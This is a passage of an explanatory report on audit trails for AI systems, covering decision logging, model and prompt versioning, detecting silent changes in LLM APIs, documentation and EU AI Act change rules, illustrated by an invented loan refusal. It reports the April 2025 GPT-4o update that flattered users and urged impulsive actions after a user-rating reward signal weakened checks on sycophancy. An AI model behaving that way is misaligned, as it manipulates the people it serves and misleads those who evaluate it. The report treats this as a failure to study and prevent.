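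For faster systems, Solozobov proposes three levels of recording. Every decision gets a lightweight record of 200 to 500 bytes. A decision that crosses a threshold, such as one for low confidence or high risk, gets a record of 2 to 5 KB with the inputs and a shortened account of the logic. High-stakes or anomalous decisions get a full record of 5 to 20 KB. Each record includes its level, so an auditor can distinguish a deliberately short record from an incomplete one. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision.

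Thresholds are hard to set well because nobody knows in advance which decisions will go wrong. An income of €2,400 is too ordinary to have triggered a fuller record. A rule to keep full records of estimates close to the cut-off would have covered this refusal, where the estimate was 9.0%, but not one where a misread income had pushed the estimate to 15%.

Random sampling has a different weakness. If the lender kept full records for a random 1% of decisions and 1 KB for the rest, it would need only about 29 GB a year, but an applicant who complained would have a 99% chance of having only a short record. Suppose the same misreading affects 40 applicants a day. The chance that one day's sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. After 30 days, the sample would contain about 12 of the 1,200 cases. That might be enough to discover the fault, but if the short records left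 out the inputs, the lender couldn't identify the other 1,188 applicants from its logs.

OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span, including the operation, the provider and the requested model, because they can help it decide whether to keep the span. The outcome doesn't exist yet, so a system that chooses at that point can't follow a rule such as "keep every refusal". To follow that rule, it would have to hold all the data until the decision was final.

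To save space in loan records, it makes more sense to limit some fields than to leave out some applicants. Every record should keep the basic facts of the decision, including the inputs, versions and any human action. The lender can sample response times and other performance data without losing much, because these rarely affect a dispute about one decision.

### When logging fails unnoticed

Well-designed records are no help if they never reach storage. In November 2025 OpenAI split a large service into smaller ones and did not set a configuration value correctly in one of them. That service stopped sending events to the audit logs that customers use to track administrative changes to their accounts, such as the creation of an access key. An unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of those logs, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. It discovered the problem only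 on 19 February 2026, after a customer reported it.

Engineers deployed a fix within two and a half hours, but they couldn't recover everything that had gone missing in the previous three months. The fault affected 18 types of event. OpenAI rebuilt what it could from other data, but it had no second record of who had carried out each action or from which network address, so those details are permanently lost. For six types of update, it could reconstruct only the most recent change to each item. These logs covered account administration, not model outputs. A lender could lose decision records in the same way, and might then know which applications were refused but not which officers confirmed the refusals.

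Such failures are hard to notice because a quiet log looks normal. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. All the services may be running with few errors while a transfer between two of them silently loses events.

Sequence numbers reveal some of these losses. If a component numbers its records before sending them, and the store receives 4,101, 4,102 and 4,104, record 4,103 is missing. But the gap appears only when a later record arrives, so a component that stops sending altogether, as the misconfigured service did, leaves no gap.

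To detect that, the lender has to compare the log with a second source. If its loan management system shows 50,000 decisions for the day and the log has 49,200, then 800 are missing, and comparing the identifiers shows which ones. The second source must not depend on the same logging path, because a dashboard that takes its figures from the log will have the same gaps. The lender should also compare the counts for each type of record and each product. If a fault wipes out the records for a product with 2% of applications, the total falls by no more than it might on a quiet day, but the count for that product falls to zero. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event, and is adding a second source, the identity of whoever made a change to its main database.

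Counting records doesn't detect empty fields. The entries that OpenAI rebuilt would be included in a count even though they don't show who acted. A daily check should also measure the share of records that contain an input reference, a model version and, where a person was involved, that person's identity.

The lender could go further and hold each refusal until the store confirms that it has the record. Solozobov cites Faramesh, a control system for AI agents that authorises and records every action before the agent carries it out, with a median authorisation time of 2.24 milliseconds. But with this approach, a logging failure would stop the lender from issuing decisions. This is usually acceptable for loans, since an applicant can wait an hour for an answer. A system that screens card payments for fraud has only a fraction of a second, so it may have to act first and check its records afterwards.

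## Identifying the exact model and settings behind an output

The record of the refused loan lists scoring model 4.2, prompt template 12 and cut-off rule 7. These labels are useful only if the lender can still find what each one referred to on 3 March 2026. If an engineer later edited the text of template 12 without changing its number, the record would point to instructions the language model never received.

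The lender can prevent this for anything it holds itself, including the scoring model and the template, but it has much less control over the rented language model.

### A model the lender holds

A model registry is a catalogue of an organisation's trained models, with an entry for each version. The entry for scoring model 4.2 should identify the exact files, give the dates when the model entered and left service, and link to the training data, the training code, the test results and the approval. An investigator can then trace one refusal back to the training data and check, for example, how many past borrowers with short employment histories it contained.

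Anyone with enough access can attach a version number to a different file, so the entry also needs a hash of the weights. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. If the lender hashes its stored copy again and gets the same characters, the file is unchanged. A mismatch doesn't always mean the weights changed, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash even if every score stays the same. The lender should therefore hash the files that its server loads. The training data and code need fixed versions too, because a link to a table of current customers leads to different data every month.

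A digital signature can show who produced a file, which a hash can't. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes each of the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest. Before loading the model, the lender's server can check that the files match the signature and that the signature came from the expected signer. This would reveal a replaced settings file even if the weights were unchanged.

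A signature doesn't show that a model is any good, or that it produced a particular output. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that signing covers stored model files, not what the model later generates. If the lender's server still had version 4.1 in memory on 3 March, a valid signature on version 4.2 would prove nothing about the refusal. The scoring service should therefore compute the hash when it loads the model and copy it into every decision record.

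### The settings around the model

On 1 March, two days before the refusal, an engineer shortened the prompt template to make the language model's answers easier to process. The engineer replaced "total regular income from all sources" in template 11 with "monthly salary" in template 12. The applicant has two jobs, which pay €2,400 and €1,000 a month, and the model returned the larger salary. That was a reasonable answer given the new wording, but the prompt should have requested total income.

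The edit did not change the weights, so if the lender had logged only the model's name, its records would show no difference between an application on 28 February and one on 3 March. The lender should therefore treat an edited template as a new version of the system, however small the edit.

One way to do this is to list every part of the configuration bundle in a manifest, with a hash for each part, and then hash the manifest. The result serves as an identifier that changes whenever any part changes. In the loan case the manifests might look like this, with the hashes left out:

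| Part | Bundle 31 | Bundle 32, released 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | 11 | 12 |
| Temperature for reading statements | 0 | 0 |
| Software that converts PDFs to text | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cut-off rule | 7 | 7 |

Each decision record should contain the identifiers of both the model and the bundle. A release date is a poor substitute, because engineers often try a change on a small share of traffic first. On 1 March, some applications may have gone through template 11 and others through template 12.

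A retrieval index, the searchable store a system fetches documents from, needs the same treatment. If the lender adds a lending policy or divides its documents into shorter passages, the same search can return different text to the same model. An index that changes daily is expensive to copy in full each time, but the lender can copy it periodically and log the additions and deletions in between.

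The exact version of a tool is harder to identify when another organisation runs it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined servers that offer tools to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, about 41% changed in meaning or destination at least once while every identifier stayed the same. A lender that uses such a tool should store the tool's description and address in the bundle and compare them with the current ones each time the system connects.

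Even a change of wording can justify creating a new version, because small changes can affect a model's answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same, altered its instructions or settings, and tested whether its answers to simple multiple-choice questions had shifted. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes such as asking for lowercase answers produced a detectable shift in at least 99% of trials. Some of the shift may have been in format rather than in the choices, but a change of format can also break the software that reads the answers.

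More serious cases occurred in 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with improperly altered standing instructions three times, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

The lender has no weights to hash for the rented language model, so it must start from the model's name. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version, while an alias refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers in the study offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias referred to.

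The form of a model's name is an unreliable guide to whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's recent model names contain no date but refer to fixed snapshots. The name gemini-3.7-flash looks like a specific version, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) documents that Google has sent requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026. So the lender has to check what the provider promises about each name.

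In 2023, in the best-known early study of such changes, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the versions handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Chauvin and colleagues note that the versions were openly different. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen to a customer who uses an alias, but it is not evidence that a fixed snapshot changed.

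Model snapshots also become unavailable. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to test them again a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the platform used for the first test. The fourth, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, will shut down in January 2027. OpenAI and Mistral state that they normally give six months' notice, but each gave three months for its model in this study. Google doesn't state a minimum notice period for its stable versions.

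The loan applicant complained four months after the refusal. A provider that gives three months' notice could announce the model's retirement after the refusal and shut the model down before the complaint. The lender should record the retirement date in its registry and, before that date, finish any tests that need the old model.

The record of an output should also include which company hosted the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. Hosts can add their own components. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same model snapshot can behave differently on the two services.

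### Changes below the version name

Even a true snapshot fixes only the model. The provider can still change the servers, the software that selects tokens, or the safety filters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults of this kind that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
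- On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- In late August, new code for selecting tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

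None of these faults involved a new model version, so a customer's log of model names would have looked normal. Anthropic was slow to find them. Users began to complain in early August, but the company's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

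Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. A lender could use dated notices like this to list every decision it made with an affected model during the fault, but it would need the provider to trace individual requests to find out which decisions went wrong. At 50,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 0.8% would affect about 400 of them. The affected requests might also be concentrated among certain users, because Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server.

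Facchini's study suggests that a snapshot's behaviour can also shift over a longer period. Facchini sent identical prompts to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later, making 5,400 calls each time. The model decided how much to invest in a startup while the founder's name and university varied. The overall pattern of nine effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005). For instance, the advantage of founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

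The evidence is moderately strong, but no single effect passed the strictest test, and the 2025 data did not include the model name that the service returned. The results also do not show what caused the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model.

### Detecting an undeclared change

The lender can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can send the same prompts regularly and compare the answers. It might create 200 fictional bank statements with known incomes and run them every day with the same template and settings. This directly tests the lender's actual task, but only for the kinds of statement in the set. If every fictional customer had only one job, the test would have missed the effect of template 12.

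A single changed answer is also weak evidence that the model or its settings changed. Servers process several requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculated probabilities. The lender therefore needs a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The customer collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the service. The reference can be a copy of published weights or, for a closed model, answers from the same service at an earlier date. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

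The test compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matching tokens. It then calculates

D = S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂

where S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the average similarities within each set and S₁₂ is the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model and settings, D should be close to zero. Suppose that answers within each set match in 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sets match in only 14. Then D = 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 12 or more, the customer concludes that the sets differ.

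The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of deliberate change, including quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save money. It was weak at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, and a difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

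Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and compare the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its answer. On a set of mostly small changes, their method scored 0.915 and the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though none in the 19 OpenAI services. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported these probabilities.

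Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens, and found them for up to 78% of the services they searched. At temperature 0, a service alternates between the two answers, and even a tiny change to the weights can make it always give the same one. The researchers watched 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

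The test by Miao and colleagues is designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model. It sends five multiple-choice prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of trials, and each audit cost less than five cents. But changed instructions can also trigger it, so a positive result doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requires a local copy of the authentic model, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

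All these methods need a reference from before the change. If the lender first tests the language model after the complaint in July, it learns nothing about 3 March. Matching results on 2 and 4 March would make a lasting change unlikely, but the tests could easily miss a brief or partial fault. If 0.8% of requests went to faulty servers at random, an average of two in 250 test requests would reach one, and there would be a 13% chance that none did. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A daily test with a 5% significance threshold would produce about 18 a year, so the lender should repeat a positive test before acting on it.

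Before starting, the lender should also check its contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, modelled on the parts lists that manufacturers use. The main formats include SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security group OWASP, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, datasets and related components. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that SPDX and CycloneDX now both have fields for AI, although few organisations use them.

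For the loan system, the bill could list the scoring model with its hash and licence, the training data, the software libraries and the rented language model. If someone discovered a flaw in one of the libraries, the lender could search its bills to find every affected system. The lender should generate a new bill for each release, since a bill from July would not describe the system that refused the loan in March.

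The formats leave out some details that affect outputs. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that SPDX 3.0 covered a model's identity, licence and test summaries fairly well, but CycloneDX 1.6 still mainly covered ordinary software. Neither had dedicated fields for quantization, adapters (small sets of added weights that modify a model), or checking the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The lender would have to add these itself.

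A bill of materials is also only a declaration. Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX describe where a model came from without verifying it cryptographically. For the rented model, the lender can enter little more than the provider, the snapshot name and links to the provider's documentation. The bill can't show which server answered at 14:03:07 on 3 March, or whether the provider had changed a filter that morning.

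Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation. The hosting company Replicate came closest. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can record the hash and request that version later. But without cryptographic proof of which model ran, the customer still has to trust that Replicate ran the version it named.

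## Documentation, approvals and changes over a system's life

The hashes of bundles 31 and 32 prove that the lender changed its prompt template on 1 March, but they don't show who approved the new wording or what that person knew about its effects. If the lender's approvals register showed only that a team leader approved template 12 that day as a "formatting change", an investigator would still not know whether anyone had tested it on applicants with two jobs. Standard documents about AI systems are unlikely to help, because each describes a system at one date.

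### What each document covers

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a document that records why someone collected a dataset, where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is unsuitable for. A datasheet for the scoring model's training data would not show what the model learned, but it might reveal that the data covers only people the lender accepted in the past, since nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

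A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, summarises a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations. The provider's card for the rented language model could report how well the model reads documents in general, but not how well it reads this lender's bank statements with template 12.

A system card covers the product built around a model, including its safeguards. OpenAI reports its safety testing in system cards for major launches, but a routine update may get only a line in the release notes.

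The technical file is the broadest of these. Annex IV of the AI Act requires it for a high-risk system, and it is written for authorities. It should cover the language model, the scoring model and the cut-off rule together.

Ojewale and colleagues describe datasheets, model cards and system cards as curated and static, because staff often compile them by hand from internal notes when a version is released. If the lender finished its documents in January, they would still describe template 11 on the day of the refusal.

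### Recording approvals as events

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose puts human decisions in the same time-ordered log as technical events. It has three types of decision:

- An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a version.
- A risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or scope.
- An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete.

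Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the model or deployment concerned, any conditions, and the supporting evidence. For example, the lender could waive its full income test for template 12 for two weeks, provided the template handles no more than 5% of applications. If the template was still running in April, or was handling every application, anyone checking the log could see that the lender had exceeded the waiver.

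The entries follow the system through its life. An organisation that trains its own foundation model starts with the sources and filtering of the training data. The lender would start later, with four stages:

- Base-model selection: the exact model and version, where the lender obtained it, any licence restrictions, the provider's documents it relied on, the intended and excluded uses, and the member of staff who owns the system.
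- Adaptation and evaluation: the prompts, retrieval index or training data used to adapt the model, what the tests covered, the limitations known at the time, and the decision to release.
- Deployment: which approved version went to which service and which customers, when, and who has the authority to change it or roll it back.
- Monitoring: the results of regular checks, along with complaints and incidents, who assessed them, what evidence they used and what they decided.

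The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters send an entry to the log after events such as the end of a training run or a change to a server's settings. Staff enter their decisions through a separate tool. The store layer adds each entry to the end of the log and links it to the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. In the use layer, an auditor can select every event for one deployment and check, for example, whether the approval came before the release.

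Companies that won't share their raw logs can exchange signed references instead. For example, the language model's provider could give the lender a reference to its own approval of a snapshot, including the version identifier and hashes, without revealing training data.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library to show that the design is feasible. It records training runs, datasets and requests to a model, lets staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line, and checks whether anyone has altered the log. Adding it to a training script takes a few lines of code.

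The library is a proof of concept, and its sample log comes from demonstration components. The researchers did not test it in a working bank or hospital, or find out whether busy managers would write useful reasons. They acknowledge that a large system could generate millions of records, and they leave confidentiality to whoever deploys the library. For requests to a model, the library stores hashes and, optionally, a short preview of the text. With the preview off, the lender could use the log to check a saved copy of the model's answer but not to recover the figure of €2,400, so it would still need its decision records.

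### How to handle a change

An audit trail is only as informative as the process that feeds it. For template 12, a sound process would have eight steps:

1. Proposal: the engineer submits the exact change and the reason for it, and lists the later steps that use the result. Here the scoring model uses the extracted income.
2. Classification: someone other than the engineer decides how much testing the change needs and who must approve it.
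3. Re-testing: the lender runs the old and new templates on the same statements and compares the incomes with verified figures.
4. Approval: a named person reviews the results, gives a reason for the decision and sets any conditions.
5. Staged release: the new template handles a small share of applications at first.
6. Monitoring: staff check measures they chose before the release, with a limit for each that triggers a rollback.
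7. Rollback: if a measure passes its limit, the lender restores the whole of bundle 31, because the old template might not work with other parts that have changed since.
8. Retirement: when the lender stops using a version for good, it records the date, the reason and the replacement, and keeps whatever it needs to investigate past decisions.

The lender went wrong when its team leader classified the edit as formatting, although it changed which income the model looked for. The lender should classify a change by what it could affect, and reconsider the classification if the test results are unexpected.

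Re-testing on randomly chosen statements might not have caught the problem, because random samples often miss rare errors. If the new wording leads to a wrong income for 40 of the 50,000 applicants each day (0.08%), a random sample of 500 statements would probably include none of them. The lender needs to deliberately include unusual cases in the test, such as people with two jobs, a pension or irregular pay.

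A staged release has the same weakness. At 5% of traffic, template 12 would handle 2,500 applications a day and misread about two of them, too few to noticeably change the overall refusal rate. It would be better to run both templates on those 2,500 applications and have staff examine every case where they extract different incomes. After a week, staff would have seen about 14 misread incomes, probably enough to notice that the applicants all had more than one source of income.

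Rolling back the template would protect future applicants but wouldn't correct past refusals. The lender would still have to use its decision records to find the people it refused under template 12 and reassess them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these steps in place when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it withdrew within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal, a score that training uses to make some responses more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward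 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users of a new version with users of the old one, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the evaluations used to decide on launches measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

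OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. An answer from that week could have come from the old model, the new model, or the new model with the changed instructions, all under the name GPT-4o. Anyone investigating a harmful answer would need the time of each change and a record of which version the user received.

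The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, but he likened the fuller account to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The fuller account is unusually useful because it sets out the warning, the favourable results and OpenAI's reason for giving the results more weight. A release record should contain the same information but be written before the launch. Afterwards, people know which warnings mattered, and if the launch succeeds they have little reason to record the others.

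The table compares what OpenAI disclosed with what the lender could have recorded about template 12. The lender's entries are invented.

| Entry in the release record | GPT-4o update | Template 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Several training changes, including a reward signal from user ratings | "Total regular income from all sources" became "monthly salary" |
| Results in favour | Good automated evaluations; positive A/B test | All 50 test answers had the right format |
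| Warnings | Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | None |
| Gaps in the tests | No launch evaluation for sycophancy | Nobody compared the incomes with verified figures |
| Decision and reason | Launch, because users who tried it responded well | Release, because it was a formatting change |
| Who decided | Not disclosed | A team leader |
| Limit that would trigger a rollback | Not disclosed | None set |

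The row for gaps is the most useful one for template 12, where nobody raised a warning. If the team leader had been required to fill it in, the missing income test would have been hard to overlook.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under this policy, testers' vague unease will sometimes delay a harmless update. If a company records every warning, including those it overrules, it can later check how often each kind of warning turned out to be right.

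### When a change makes a new system

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" turns a high-risk system into a new one for legal purposes. The provider must then repeat the conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to a system already in use is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose for which it was assessed.

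The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded more broadly than the definition. It includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, so it is unclear how likely an effect on compliance has to be for a change to count.

Many routine changes are hard to classify as substantial or not. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds new data and video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying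 language model. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

Template 12 did not change the intended purpose of the lender's system, so the question is whether it affected compliance, particularly with the accuracy requirement. The lender could argue that it did not, because 99.92% of applicants were unaffected. But the error was systematic for certain people with more than one job, and CERRE suggests that regulators consider effects on bias as well as on overall performance. Both positions are reasonable, and the lender should record its reasoning at the time.

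The lender would also assess its own system, because the European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of credit-scoring systems to carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. For a new assessment, however, CERRE notes that the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

A change to one system can also make another work less well. In a second example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a separate system uses that score to set its alarms after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its scores, so the second may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed. The update probably isn't a substantial modification of the first system. The lender's scoring model depends on the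 language model's income figures in the same way.

If a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought, it takes over the provider's duties. The July 2026 amendments, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specify the help the original provider must give, including technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The same applies when a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out that use. A lender planning to build a credit tool on a general-purpose assistant should check whether the provider has ruled out that use before it starts.

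### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Manufacturers normally need a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The plans are optional, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that they have three parts:

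- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

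One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (how well it recognises real lesions and avoids false alarms) stay above a set level. If the manufacturer retrains the model to be 20% faster and tests show that it performs as well as before, the manufacturer can release the new version after documenting the change. But if it wants doctors to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover doses. It generally also needs one to change the plan itself, including to relax a target that it has failed to meet.

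The lender could write a similar plan for its prompt templates and include it in its initial conformity assessment. The plan might allow wording changes if the model still extracts the correct income from at least 99% of a fixed set of statements, and from at least 98% of those with several sources of income. A change that met these thresholds would have a good claim to be "foreseen or planned" under the AI Act. The Act expressly exempts predetermined changes only for systems that continue to learn in use, but its general definition of a substantial modification isn't limited to such systems. FDA staff review a manufacturer's plan, but nobody outside the lender would have to approve this one. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A lender could define it so broadly that almost no change counted as unforeseen.

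The lender should also compare every new version with the one it originally assessed. If it compares each version only with the previous one and lets accuracy fall by up to half a percentage point each time, ten acceptable changes could reduce accuracy by five points.

A plan can set conditions only for problems that somebody has anticipated. If the lender's test set had no applicants with two jobs, template 12 would have passed. OpenAI's evaluations similarly did not measure sycophancy. The FDA's cumulative assessment might have helped there by directing attention to how the training changes worked together.

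### Paperwork and practice

Critics complain that this kind of documentation turns into paperwork that staff produce for auditors while the real decisions happen elsewhere. Published model cards partly support this complaint. On Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, over 60% of models have no card and fewer than 15% have a reported accuracy, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Many of those models are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card, but that the cards varied widely in quality and structure.

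Model cards tend to have gaps in the parts that matter most for accountability. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Only about 60% listed uses the model was unsuitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how someone might understand the model's outputs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards explicitly discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse, but these cards were about twice as long as even the typical card for a popular model.

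A complete model card may not be a reliable guide to the model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 cards by hand and found only a weak correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that many bills of materials had text in the description field that described little, so counting filled fields overstates their quality.

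This evidence is about public documents, which developers mostly write voluntarily. A bank's internal files may be much better, since supervisors can demand to see them, or they may have the same faults.

One reply to the critics is that the release process should produce the records. When a server loads template 12, the software can log the time and the hash without anyone having to remember. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the rules for high-risk systems could require an approval in the log before any deployment. If the lender's release software enforced this, a missing entry would stop the release, so an engineer could not put a template into service first and complete the form later.

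This works well for missing or outdated records, but less well for thoughtless approvals. Software can require the team leader to give a reason, but it can't prevent an inadequate one such as "formatting change". It also wouldn't have captured the misgivings of OpenAI's testers unless somebody had asked for them and typed them in. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to write the documents. This could save time, but it can't recover a test result or an objection that nobody recorded. There is little evidence yet that audit trails change how people behave, and Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments to find out whether they do.

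The lender can at least check its approvals for rubber-stamping, as it can with a loan officer's confirmations. It could compare when each approver opened the test results with when they gave approval, and count how many proposals each approver rejected or sent back in the past year.

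## Protecting the records, and deciding how long to keep them

Comparing approval times is pointless if the approver can edit the log. The loan officer also has a motive to edit the log, because record 7041-C shows that the officer confirmed the refusal in 41 seconds without opening any bank statements. Someone with enough access to the database could change "no statements" to "three statements" and leave no trace of the original.

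The lender can't make the log impossible to alter, since somebody has to administer the database. But it can make the log tamper-evident, so that an auditor can detect a change afterwards.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each log entry to the one before it. The logging software joins the previous entry's hash to the text of the new entry and hashes the two together. For three of the loan records:

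h₁ = H(7041-B)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ 7041-C)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ 7041-D)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means "joined end to end". The table uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters, and leaves out the other applicants' records that would come between these three.

| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after someone edits 7041-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7041-B | 9.0% chance of default; refuse | 9f2c | 9f2c |
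| 7041-C | Officer confirmed; opened no statements | 41d7 | e85a |
| 7041-D | Letter giving "short employment history" | b603 | 7c19 |

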